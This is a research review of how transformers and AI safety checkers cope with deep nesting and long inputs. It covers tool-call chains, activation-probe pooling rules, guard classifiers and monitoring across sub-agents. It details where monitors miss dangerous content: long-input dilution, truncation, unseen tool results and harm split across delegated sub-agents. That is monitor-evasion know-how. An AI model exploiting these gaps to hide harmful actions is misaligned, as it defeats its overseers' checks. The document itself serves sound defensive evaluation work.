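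| 102–150 brackets, depth up to 10 | 36.3% | 96.0% |
| 2–50 brackets, any depth | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| 52–100 brackets, any depth | 21.8% | 75.1% |

Greater length alone made the transformer fail. Bhattamishra and colleagues suspect the positional encodings are the cause, because the model had not trained on positions beyond 50. Part of the drop comes from the strict scoring, since the model has more chances to make a mistake in a longer string. But if mistakes were independent, the scores of 92.1% and 36.3% would correspond to error rates of about 0.1% and 0.8% per symbol, so the error rate also rose roughly sevenfold.

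On strings of 52 to 100 brackets, the transformer's accuracy was 92.1% with the depth limit and 21.8% without it. The two models had different training data, so depth may not explain the whole gap, but the LSTM's accuracy also fell without the limit.

For the test of depth, all strings had 2 to 100 brackets. The researchers trained the models on strings up to depth 15 and tested them on five sets of increasingly deep strings. Accuracy declined gradually, and the transformers did better than the LSTMs. The LSTMs had done better on longer strings, which is a good reason not to use a test of length as a substitute for a test of depth, or the reverse.

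Even this design doesn't hold length completely fixed. A string of depth 20 needs at least 40 brackets, so the deeper sets must contain fewer short strings. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using plans that all have 194 tokens, regardless of depth. Each plan contains 48 subgoals, each with an opening and a closing bracket. At each closing bracket, the model must identify which of eight types of subgoal is ending. A plan counts as solved only if all 48 answers are right.

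Zhang and colleagues trained 120 small transformers with 2 to 12 layers on plans up to a depth of 2, 4, 6 or 8. For each one, they measured the largest depth at which it still solved at least half of the plans:

| Deepest training plans | Largest depth solved at least half the time |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4–5 |
| 6 | 6–9 |
| 8 | 9–12 |

These ranges cover the 114 models that learned their training depths reliably. They generalized at most four levels beyond their training data. The number of layers, network width and type of positional encoding made no systematic difference. Even two-layer models learned plans eight levels deep, so they can't have been removing one level of brackets per layer.

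This result doesn't fit the paper's theoretical assumption that the depth a single pass can resolve is proportional to the number of layers. The assumption may still hold for larger depths or harder tasks. In the paper's main experiments, transformers had to combine given numbers into a target number by searching through many possibilities. With learned position vectors, deep and narrow models beat shallow and wide ones by up to 11 percentage points. With rotary encodings, which depend only on the distance between tokens, the gap shrank to less than one point.

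Zhang and colleagues used a program to split plans that were too deep for a model into pieces no deeper than the training plans. The program put an empty subgoal wherever it had removed a deeper part and gave each piece to the model separately. On average, the models solved at least 98.7% of the deep plans this way, compared with at most 4% in one pass. The program had to find where each subgoal began and ended, which is easy with correctly written brackets and harder with an agent's commands.

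The comparison of seven theories by Altabaa and colleagues, described in the previous section, included four bracket tasks. The tasks used one or two types of bracket and either limited nesting depth to 4 or set no limit. When training and test strings had the same length, a four-layer transformer solved both depth-4 tasks at every length up to 256, but it solved the tasks without a depth limit only up to length 64.

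When the researchers instead trained on lengths up to 32 and tested on lengths up to 256, none of the 27 configurations solved either depth-4 task at length 256, although both tasks count as easy under all six theories that make a prediction. A model can therefore learn a shallow nesting task perfectly at a given length and still fail on longer strings with the same shallow nesting.

On Dyck-1 with unlimited depth, one of the 135 trained models (27 configurations with five seeds each) succeeded up to length 256. It used no positional encoding, which suits the counting program above because that program doesn't use positions. The other four seeds of the same configuration failed.

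Yao and colleagues had better results on longer strings when nesting depth was limited. They encoded position i in a string of length n as the single number i/n, and their transformers stayed almost perfectly accurate well beyond the training lengths. Learned and sinusoidal position encodings generalized poorly in the same experiments. Computing i/n requires the total length in advance, so a checker could use this encoding on a finished transcript but not while scoring a response token by token.

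In tests by Altabaa and colleagues, bracket tasks were also among the few that GPT-5 failed with reasoning turned on. The prompts asked for the set of possible next symbols at every position, and the researchers think this unusual answer format probably caused the failures. The results are therefore weak evidence about how well large models follow nesting.

### Nested data

Agents regularly read and write nested data. For example, a customer record in JSON might contain a list of orders, with a list of items in each order and a set of prices for each item. *Structure-BiEval* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 open-weight models write such data.

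Their procedure starts from a correct file. A program describes every value in plain English, for example "the path root/users/id contains the value 101". The model has to rebuild the file from this description in a given format. A second program then breaks both files into triples of path, name and value, and divides the number of triples they share by the number that occur in either. A correct value in the wrong place lowers the score twice, because one triple is missing and another is extra. An output with a syntax error, such as a missing bracket, scores zero.

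Performance dropped sharply once nesting went beyond three levels. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, scored 0.93 on simple data and 0.69 on nested data. The simple and nested files had different contents, so depth may not explain all of the difference. Files with syntax errors scored zero, so a lower average can also come from a few such files rather than from small mistakes in many.

DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, had the largest drop on nested data, at 67.6%, compared with about 24% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training for written reasoning may weaken a model's ability to keep track of deep structures. Their other results make this doubtful as a general rule, and the problem may well be specific to DeepSeek-R1. Across all the hierarchical data, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.74, but the reasoning model Kimi-k2-thinking scored 0.85, slightly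 above DeepSeek-V3.1 at 0.84.

### Chains of tool calls

In 2024, two benchmarks measured how well language models plan chains of calls in which later calls need the results of earlier ones. Han, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *NESTOOLS*, tested 22 models on 1,000 requests. In one example from the paper, a user asks which wine sold best in California on October 8, 2023, where the wine comes from, and how much of it that place exported on the same day. This takes three calls:

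1. Look up the best-selling wine in California on that date.
2. Look up the origin of that wine.
3. Look up how much of that wine its place of origin exported that day.

The dependency depth is three, and the last call needs both the name of the wine from the first call and the place from the second. This pattern had the lowest average score of all the dependency patterns that Han and colleagues compared. Every model they examined by depth also became worse at choosing the right tools as depth increased.

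In *NESTFUL*, Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2024) ran the tool calls that models wrote and checked the final answer. GPT-4o, one of the best models tested, got the right answer on 60% of more than 1,800 tasks, and its calls fully matched the reference solution on 28%. The strongest models were right about 75% of the time when only one call depended on another, but accuracy fell sharply with two or more dependencies.

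Depth is probably not the only cause of this drop. The benchmark combines 1,415 mathematics problems, which average 5.1 calls, with 446 programming tasks, which average 2.1. The deeper chains therefore probably come mostly from the mathematics problems and contain more calls in total.

In these tests, the model had to write the whole chain of calls in advance, with placeholders for results it had not yet seen. Basu and colleagues also let some models make one call at a time and read each result before choosing the next. The success rate rose from 7% to 30% for Mixtral-8x22B and from 43% to 46% for DeepSeek-V3, but fell from 16% to 7% for the smaller Hammer2.0-7b. The comparison is rough because the prompts also differed in other ways. Current models are far stronger than any of these, so the absolute numbers are mainly of historical interest.

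Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on 11 open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt lists short functions, most of which call another function on the list, and asks for the value of the outermost one. Comment lines fill up the list so that the prompt has the same length at every depth. A chain of three calls looks like this:

- lamp(x) = x + 2
- door(x) = lamp(x) + 3
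- bell(x) = door(x) + 1

The model is asked for the value of bell(4). It has to trace bell to door and door to lamp, then add 2, 3 and 1 to 4, all before it writes the answer. The researchers allowed at most eight tokens of output, too few to write out the steps.

They compared this with a procedure that asks for one level at a time, starting from the innermost function:

1. The model gets the full list and the question lamp(4). It answers 4 + 2 = 6.
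2. A program replaces the line for lamp with the value 6 and asks for door(4). The model answers 6 + 3 = 9.
3. The program replaces the line for door with the value 9 and asks for bell(4). The model answers 9 + 1 = 10.

Only the final answer counts. If the model makes a mistake in step 1, the program passes the wrong value on, so the final answer will almost certainly be wrong.

When the models answered immediately, they got 88% to 100% of answers right at depth 1, but no model exceeded 52% at depth 4 or 15% at depth 8. Each function adds 1, 2 or 3. If these values are equally likely, guessing that the functions add 2 on average would be right about 17% of the time at depth 8, so the models did no better than that guess.

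With one level per call, eight of the 11 models got between 43% and 99% right at depth 8, up from between 1% and 15%. Mistral-Small-24B got 70% of the chains right at depth 24, or about 98.5% accuracy per call. The three OLMo-2 models hardly benefited at depth 8, where they got 4% to 6% right, and splitting the question made their results worse at depth 2.

Four of the models could solve two or three levels at once at least 80% of the time, so the researchers also tested them with pieces of that size. A chain of eight then took three or four calls instead of eight, but accuracy was only 24% to 51%, compared with 43% to 99% for the same models with one level per call. Errors compound across calls, so four calls that are each right 80% of the time give a correct final answer about 41% of the time, while eight calls that are each right 98% of the time do so about 85% of the time.

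The researchers also added the order of the calls to the prompt so that the model didn't have to trace them. On average this changed the accuracy of immediate answers by at most nine percentage points, so tracing the order was apparently not the main difficulty.

This experiment is most relevant to checkers that answer without first reasoning in writing, as most guard classifiers do. An LLM monitor that reasons in writing could work through lamp, door and bell one after another in a single response, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this and turned off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode. A checker that sees tool results also doesn't have to work out what each call returned, because the transcript contains the value. The monitor in Anthropic's auto mode does not receive tool results, so it has to infer what the earlier calls produced.

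### Tests of safety checkers on nested calls and sub-agents

The models in these experiments either solved nested problems or produced nested structures, whereas a safety checker has to judge a structure that another model produced. A brief literature search found no experiment that reports a checker's miss rate or false-alarm rate by nesting depth, dependency depth or number of sub-agent layers, though one may exist.

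The closest studies compare judgments of single steps with judgments of whole sessions. *StepGuard* (2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter guard for agents that judged 84.8% of single steps and 83.0% of whole sessions correctly. AgentDoG, another guard of the same size, was better than the model it was built on at judging whole sessions but worse at judging single steps. Guards designed for ordinary text performed especially poorly when a judgment required reasoning about tool use over several steps.

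That last finding suggests that dependencies between steps cause trouble, but it doesn't measure the effect of depth, because it averages over all steps, and one may depend on no earlier call while another depends on a chain of ten. *ToolSafe* (2026) has the same limitation. It compares guards on single tool calls from several benchmarks, and its own guard, TS-Guard, did best overall at telling three levels of risk apart. That average doesn't show how well TS-Guard would do on long chains of calls.

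*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) compares a single agent with a pair in which a main agent can pass the task to a subordinate. It records whether the main agent refuses a harmful request, removes the harmful part before delegating, or passes the request on with the harmful part intact. In a further condition, the subordinate has tools, and the study counts how often the subordinate makes a malicious call. The paper argues that delegation creates a risk even if no agent is malicious and each is aligned when it works alone. But it tests the agents' own refusals, not a separate checker, and covers only one layer of delegation.

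There is also a theoretical reason to expect a checker to miss unsafe behavior if it judges sub-agents one by one. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that safety is not compositional, meaning that a system can be unsafe even if every agent in it is safe. The proof constructs two agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe when they can send each other messages. For example, one sub-agent might read an access key to test a login, and another might upload a log file to an outside server. Each task could be harmless alone, but if the key ends up in the log, the two together leak it. A checker that reads each sub-agent's transcript separately could approve both. The theorem does not establish how common such cases are.

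Longer chains of delegation also make it harder for a checker to get the text it needs to check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) considers an agent A that delegates to B, which delegates part of the work to C. A may be unable to monitor C directly. In the paper's arrangement, B monitors C and sends A a short report, such as a completion notice with a quality score, and A monitors how well B monitors C. A then learns of a dangerous command by C only if B notices and reports it. If C delegated to another agent, D, a warning about D would have to pass through two such reports.

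Anthropic's monitor encounters sub-agents in everyday use, but its published miss rate is based on 52 dangerous actions, too few to estimate that rate reliably for each layer of delegation.

Adapting Zhang and colleagues' function-chain experiment could fill this gap. Instead of adding numbers, the functions would read, change and send files, and the checker would have to decide whether the outermost call is safe. Comment lines would again keep the length constant, so a rise in the miss rate could be attributed to depth. The danger would have to come from the combination of functions, such as one that reads an access key and another that sends whatever it receives to an outside server. If a single line were openly harmful, the checker could find it without following the chain.

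## Activation probes: how averages lose a short signal and maxima raise false alarms

Experiments that vary the length of a safety checker's input are easier to find than experiments that vary its nesting depth. Kramár and colleagues tested in detail how activation probes trained on short inputs perform on very long prompts. Some probes that caught most short attacks missed almost every long one. Others caught every long attack but also flagged many or most of the harmless long prompts. Both failures come mainly from the pooling rule.

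### Four pooling rules

Suppose an input has n tokens and the probe gives each token j a score s(j), which is higher the more suspicious the token looks. Four common rules for combining the scores are:

- Mean = [s(1) + … + s(n)] / n
- Maximum = the largest of s(1), …, s(n)
- Maximum of rolling means = the largest average over any T consecutive tokens, [s(i) + … + s(i+T−1)] / T
- Attention = [w(1)·s(1) + … + w(n)·s(n)] / [w(1) + … + w(n)], where w(j) = exp(a(j))

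In attention pooling, the probe learns a second number for each token, a(j), which determines how much the token counts, as attention does inside a transformer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared all four rules and a softmax variant in which a token's score also sets its weight.

An attention probe can read a long input cheaply. When a new token arrives, the probe updates its current average A as follows:

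new A = A + β·(s − A)

Here s is the new token's score, and β is its weight divided by the sum of all weights so far, including its own. The probe needs to store only the average and the sum, however long the input gets. But the sum grows with every token, so after many harmless tokens, a harmful token of a given weight hardly moves the average.

### Fifty harmful tokens in 100 and in 900,000

In this invented example, a probe scores each of 50 consecutive harmful tokens +6 and every harmless token −2. The alarm goes off if the pooled score is above 0. In the attention version, a(j) is 8 higher for harmful tokens than for harmless ones, so each harmful token gets as much weight as about 2,981 (e⁸) harmless tokens.

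| Pooling rule | Score in 100 tokens | Score in 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | +2 | −1.9996 |
| Attention | +6.0 | −0.9 |
| Maximum | +6 | +6 |
| Maximum of rolling means (10 tokens) | +6 | +6 |

The mean in the short input is (50 × 6 − 50 × 2) / 100 = 2. In the long input it is (50 × 6 − 899,950 × 2) / 900,000 ≈ −1.9996, almost exactly the −2 that an input with no harmful tokens would score. The mean falls to 0 at 200 tokens, when the harmful passage is still a quarter of the input.

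With attention pooling, the score stays above 0 for much longer inputs, until around 447,000 tokens. In the short input, the harmful tokens receive 50 × 2,981 / (50 × 2,981 + 50) of the weight, or 99.97%. In the long input, they receive 50 × 2,981 / (50 × 2,981 + 899,950), or about 14%.

A lead of 8 already gives the harmful tokens nearly all the weight in a 100-token input, so training on short inputs does little to increase the lead. In a 900,000-token input, the harmful tokens would need a lead of about 12 to receive 90% of the weight.

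Taking the maximum score keeps the signal from a short harmful passage, but a long harmless input has many more chances to trigger a false alarm. An input of 900,000 tokens contains 90,000 separate windows of ten tokens. If each window has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a false alarm, and the windows are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99999^90,000, or about 59%. For an input of 100 tokens, it is 0.01%. To keep the chance for the long input at 1%, the operator would need to lower the chance per window to about 1 in 9 million.

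Neighbouring passages in real inputs resemble each other, so false alarms tend to cluster in the same inputs, and fewer inputs have at least one than if windows were independent. But the share of inputs with a false alarm still rises with length. Chunking has the same problem if one suspicious piece is enough to flag the whole transcript.

Rolling means offer some protection against false alarms. If one harmless token among the −2s mistakenly scores +6, the maximum is +6 and triggers an alarm, but the mean of a ten-token window containing it is only (6 − 9 × 2) / 10 = −1.2. In this example, at least three of the ten tokens must score +6 to trigger an alarm, so a rolling mean would miss a harmful passage with only one or two high-scoring tokens in every ten.

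Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had already pointed out that a mean can hide a short dangerous passage in a long input. They trained a probe with mean pooling, but when running it they kept a moving average of its scores, E(j) = ½·s(j) + ½·E(j−1), and took the highest value as the final score. On prompts about biological weapons, the mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier in the comparison. The moving-average probe did better than a classifier that used about 2% as much compute as the main model.

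However, this moving average has a very short memory, so a single mistaken +6 among −2s raises it to ½ × 6 − ½ × 2 = +2, enough to set off the alarm in the example.

### How Google DeepMind built and ran the test

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training data consisted of 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. They trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on a separate validation set.

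They also used the validation set to choose each probe's threshold. It contained only short attacks and ordinary short prompts, and the chosen threshold minimised

5 × miss rate + 50 × false-alarm rate

One extra percentage point of false alarms therefore counted as much as ten points of misses. The researchers chose these weights because attacks are very rare in real traffic. They then applied the same threshold to the long prompts, so the results show what happens when an operator tunes a checker on short inputs and uses it unchanged on long ones.

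To build a long harmless prompt, they took a user's real coding request and removed personal information. They asked Gemini to recall several related GitHub repositories, kept those with permissive licences, and added their code before or after the request until the prompt was close to the maximum length of 1,040,000 tokens.

The researchers built the long attacks in a similar way, putting a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They had 2,147 such prompts but removed 1,711 because the underlying requests also occurred in the short training data. Most of the published miss rates are multiples of 1/231, which suggests that the final test used 231 long attacks. There were 812 harmless long prompts.

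Except for two simple linear probes, the designs pass each hidden state through a small neural network before scoring it and have several heads, each with its own learned scores. In the MultiMax design, each head takes the maximum over all tokens, and the probe adds up the results. The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average within every run of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

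Another design came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at a form of maximum pooling on its own.

### Results on short and long prompts

The table shows miss rates for attacks and false-alarm rates for ordinary coding prompts. The last three rows are for Gemini models prompted to classify the input.

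| Checker | Misses, short | Misses, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, maximum of moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in testing | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
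| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Rolling attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 9.74% | 4.76% | 0.1% | 1.72% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 13.42% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The mean probe caught about two of the 231 long attacks. The attention probe caught about 28 and raised no false alarms on the 812 harmless long prompts. Dilution produces this pattern. The paper's text says the attention probe raises too many false alarms on long inputs, which contradicts its own results. According to Chen and colleagues, dilution also explains most of the detection that guard classifiers lose on long inputs.

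The short and long attacks contain different requests, so small differences between the two columns mean little. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's higher detection rate on the long attacks probably isn't due to their length. But harder requests can't explain the mean probe's sharp drop in detection, since Flash caught 94% of the same long attacks.

The probe trained with attention and tested with MultiMax gives the clearest evidence that pooling matters. Changing the pooling rule after training reduced the miss rate on long attacks from 87.88% to zero but raised the false alarm rate from zero to 43.97%. The hidden states already contained information about the attack, but averaging had obscured it.

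MultiMax with 20 heads flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.12% of harmless short ones. The 82.14% figure would probably change if the probe were retrained, because MultiMax results varied a lot between training runs. When the researchers gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5, which favours higher thresholds, the same design flagged 23.4% of harmless long prompts, which would still be far too many for most uses.

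Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling attention probe for further experiments. It missed about seven of the 231 long attacks and flagged ten of the 812 harmless prompts. With so few attacks, its true miss rate on prompts like these could plausibly be between 1.5% and 6%. The result also depends on the threshold. With the lower weight on misses, the probe missed 9.96% of long attacks and flagged 0.37% of harmless prompts.

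The rolling probe reliably outperforms plain attention, but not the AlphaEvolve design. To measure how much luck in training affected the results, the researchers repeatedly resampled their 100 training runs and compared the best probe of each design. Rolling attention had a lower overall error than plain attention in more than 99.6% of resamples, but beat the AlphaEvolve design in only 51%.

The claim that these designs generalize from short data alone needs some qualification. The AlphaEvolve search received feedback on some long prompts, although the final probe's training data contained none. The researchers chose the rolling probe after seeing each design's results on the test sets, which included the long prompts. Its figures may therefore be slightly optimistic, but this could hardly explain the difference between 3% and 88%.

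Even a false-alarm rate of 1.23% would be a problem if the probe were used alone. If one in 10,000 long prompts is an attack, the probe would raise about 127 false alarms for every attack it caught.

Among the prompted models, only Flash Lite got much worse on longer inputs. It missed over half of the long attacks, and its false-alarm rate fell slightly, so it was mostly calling long inputs safe. Flash and Pro did about as well on long attacks as on short ones. All three models date from 2025, and the attacks were explicit requests, so the results don't show how well a current model would notice a dangerous command in an agent's transcript.

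### Training on long prompts

The attention probe that also trained on long prompts missed only 1.34% of long attacks, with 1.17% false alarms. Attention pooling can therefore handle a million tokens, and the earlier failure came from the training data. In the invented example, the probe would learn a lead of 12 instead of 8 only if its training data required it.

Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. A long prompt produces up to a million hidden states, and a full set of such prompts doesn't fit in the memory of the specialised chips, so the researchers had to build a system that moved data in and out during training. The extra cost matters a great deal to a team that wants to try thousands of designs, as AlphaEvolve did. It may well be acceptable to a company that has already settled on a design and needs one good probe, because probes are so small.

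A simpler option might be to keep the attention probe and lower its threshold for long inputs. In the invented example, the long harmful input scores −0.9 and a harmless one scores −2, so a threshold of −1.5 would separate them. The real attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts, which suggests that its threshold could also be lowered somewhat. But the published rates all use one threshold per probe, so they don't show how many more attacks a lower one would catch. Lowering the threshold would barely help the mean probe, because its scores for the two example inputs differ by only 0.0004.

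### Asking a language model about uncertain cases

In a cascade, a checker that uses little compute handles the clear cases and sends the rest to one that uses more. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with two thresholds for the probe's score. The system allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends those in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify.

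A cascade of this kind had a lower average error than Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The average covers all the test sets. It uses the same weights for misses and false alarms as before, plus a weight of 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. The paper gives the share of prompts that went to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The uncertainty ranges of most of the systems compared overlap, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the cost saving.

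The average error doesn't show how the cascade did on long prompts. The cascade can correct a probe's mistake only if the score falls between the two thresholds, which sends the prompt to the language model. A long attack that the mean probe scores at −1.9996 is indistinguishable from a harmless prompt by its score, so the cascade would send it to the language model only if it also sent nearly all the harmless prompts. With maximum pooling, the attacks reach the language model, but so do many harmless long prompts, which take the most compute to read.

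Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a similar system at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. In a shadow deployment in December 2025, the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score was a weighted combination of the probe's score and the second classifier's score, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

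Anthropic's probe reads hidden states from every layer and can raise an alarm at any point in a response. It effectively takes a maximum over the whole exchange, so a single misjudged token can cause a false alarm. The researchers therefore averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training. They also concentrated training on the parts of an exchange that the probe scored as most suspicious. In their tests, each change reduced the share of successful attacks, and combining them worked best.

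Those tests cut every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens, and the 0.05% covers traffic of all lengths, so neither figure shows how often the system flags harmless sessions of several hundred thousand tokens. Google used the findings of Kramár and colleagues when it added probes to detect misuse to the public versions of Gemini, but the error rates in their paper come from the test sets, not live traffic.

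### Short tests can favour the wrong rule

The ranking of the pooling rules often reverses on short inputs. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Their inputs had at most about 4,000 tokens. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best overall, while the maximum and the maximum of rolling means did worse. They think this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, and only the first three rules use every token.

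The task may explain part of the reversal, since a request for a cyberattack can be obvious from one sentence. But Kramár and colleagues got a similar result on 12 ordinary text-classification datasets with another model, Gemma 2 9B. The training and test data were alike, and plain attention did slightly better than rolling attention.

Comparing the probes on short prompts was also misleading for the cyberattack data. On short attacks and ordinary short prompts, the weighted error was 1.2% for plain attention and 1.4% for rolling attention. A developer who tested only on those prompts would have chosen plain attention, which missed 88% of the long attacks.

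Some dilution can occur even within a single sentence. McKenzie and colleagues found that their attention probe could give a harmful request a lower score if it followed a harmless one. In their example, a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary is followed by a request for instructions on harassing people in the street.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) gives more evidence from a different task, detecting false statements in long answers. Maximum pooling had the highest average AUROC in all six conditions. For answers by the model Mistral-Nemo, its lead over mean pooling grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points when the length limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. However, a method with a higher AUROC can still raise more false alarms at a fixed threshold, which is how maximum pooling failed on Gemini.

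Attention pooling can do worse than a mean. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), it was consistently worse, especially on long responses. The paper's explanation is that an attention probe also has to learn which tokens matter, and it has little data to learn this from if dangerous examples are rare. Giving both classes equal weight in training narrowed the gap on long responses but didn't close it.

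Recent work on safety probes still uses rules that don't take a maximum. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses mean pooling, attention pooling and the last token's score. Good results with these rules on short text are weak evidence that they work on long transcripts.

### What the long prompts leave untested

The prompts in the Gemini test are either under 10,000 tokens or close to a million. Many agent transcripts fall in between, and the results don't show where in that range the mean and attention probes start to fail. In the invented example, the two rules fail at 200 and 447,000 tokens, so the length at which a probe starts to fail could vary greatly.

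Each long attack also contains a complete harmful request in one place, surrounded by code from public repositories. This suits maximum and rolling pooling, which need only one suspicious passage. But in an agent's session, several steps that each look harmless can be dangerous together. A probe might detect the combination, since the hidden state of a late token can contain information about earlier tokens, but the long prompts don't test whether it does.

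The closest evidence comes from conversations in which the harmful purpose emerges over several turns. Kramár and colleagues generated these with a language model and didn't pad them with code. The rolling attention probe missed 26.25% of them, about three times its miss rate on short single prompts, and flagged 11.48% of harmless conversations about security that resembled the attacks. The moving-average probe missed only 5.41% of the attacks but flagged 75.41% of the harmless conversations.

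All these probes check what a user sends to the model. In the hypothetical session of 600,000 tokens, the user's request is innocent, and the sub-agent writes the command that sends out the access keys. Catching that command would require a probe trained to recognize dangerous actions in the model's own output. The researchers leave training such a probe to future work.

Some users may also see more false alarms on long prompts than the test measured, because its harmless long prompts came from ordinary coding requests. On short prompts, the rolling probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests but 6.71% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. The test had no long, harmless cybersecurity prompts, such as a security engineer's day-long search for vulnerabilities in their own company's code. Such a session could contain thousands of passages that resemble an attack, and with maximum or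 rolling pooling, one is enough to raise an alarm.

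## Guard classifiers trained on short text

Guard classifiers don't need the pooling rules that caused trouble for activation probes, because they process the text with their own attention layers and give one verdict. But attention also has to pick out a short dangerous passage, which is easier in the short inputs that developers use for training and testing. Across the 17 benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used as source data for *LongGuard*, the average prompt length ranges from 8 to 182 words.

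The guard in *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, is a typical example of fine-tuning, although its training examples are agent transcripts rather than chats. Each example consists of a transcript x and a label y, either "safe" or "unsafe". A template puts instructions before the transcript and asks for a verdict after it. Training then adjusts the weights of a pretrained language model to minimise

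loss = −Σ log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.2 for a dangerous transcript, that transcript adds 1.61 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11. Lengths that don't occur in the training data have no influence on the loss, so a guard can fit its short examples with a rule that fails on long inputs, as transformers did on PARITY.

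### Harm that was cut off and harm that was misjudged

Suppose a guard accepts 512 tokens and the harmful sentence starts at token 3,000. If the software truncates the input, the guard never receives the sentence, and more training would not help. A guard with a larger limit could receive the sentence and still misclassify it as safe. Both failures count the same in the miss rate, but they need different remedies. A tester can tell them apart by comparing the position of the harmful passage with the token limit.

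Splitting a long input into windows avoids truncating it. *AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj et al., 2025) tested this with Llama Prompt Guard 2, a very small classifier with a 512-token limit, using overlapping windows and taking the highest score. On public attack benchmarks, which are mostly short prompts, the classifier missed 23% of attacks and flagged 17% of harmless inputs. On records of agents' work up to 32,000 tokens long, it missed 25% of attacks but flagged 71% of harmless records. The two test sets differ in content as well as length, but taking the highest score over many windows would be expected to produce more false alarms.

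The third option is to reject the input. Kasundra and colleagues left Llama Guard 2 out of the agent test because the model accepts only about 8,000 tokens. In a live system, the operator still has to decide whether to block the rejected input, let it through unchecked or send it to another checker.

### Detection from 256 to 32,768 words

Chen and colleagues tested 13 open guard models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. They padded short passages from the benchmarks with Wikipedia text until the input reached one of eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words (roughly 43,000 tokens). They put the passage at one of five positions, and the surrounding text was either random or on a similar topic. They used 2,200 dangerous and 1,600 harmless inputs at each length.

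The average miss rate rose from 24% at 256 words to 75% at 32,768 words. For the two Qwen3Guard models, which have strict and loose settings, the average uses the strict one. The table shows nine of the models.

| Guard | Misses, 256 words | Misses, 4,096 words | Misses, 32,768 words | False alarms, 256 words | False alarms, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 16% | 19% | 31% | 19% | 20% |
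| PolyGuard-7B | 8% | 13% | 50% | 33% | 22% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 12% | 37% | 56% | 19% | 11% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 12% | 20% | 67% | 15% | 5% |
| NemotronGuard V2-8B | 36% | 83% | 75% | 8% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 34% | 74% | 86% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 4-12B | 45% | 91% | 93% | 7% | 1% |
| WildGuard-7B | 14% | 86% | 99.9% | 16% | 43% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 59% | 93% | 100% | 4% | 0% |

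As inputs got longer, most of the guards moved toward labeling everything safe, as the mean probe did on Gemini. NemotronGuard V2 missed slightly fewer dangerous inputs at 32,768 words than at 4,096, although the paper describes the loss of detection as monotonic.

WildGuard also failed to give a readable verdict in 40% of its outputs at the longest length. The study counts these as errors on both dangerous and harmless inputs. An operator could lower the miss rate by treating unreadable outputs as alarms.

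ShieldGemma builds on Gemma 2, whose context window is 8,192 tokens, so the three longest input sizes don't fit in the window. But the guard already missed 93% of dangerous inputs at 4,096 words, which do fit, so its failure came mostly from misclassifying inputs rather than from the window limit.

GPT-OSS-SafeGuard held up best. It writes out its reasoning before answering, but so do GuardReasoner and NemotronReasoning-4B, which missed 56% and 85% at the longest length. Reasoning alone therefore doesn't explain GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's result. Its larger size may have helped.

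Guards detected harmful passages more often at the start or end of an input than in the middle. For prompts, this difference grew from 7 percentage points at 256 words to 31 at 16,384 words. An agent's dangerous command can occur anywhere in a session, so a test that always puts it at the end would be too easy.

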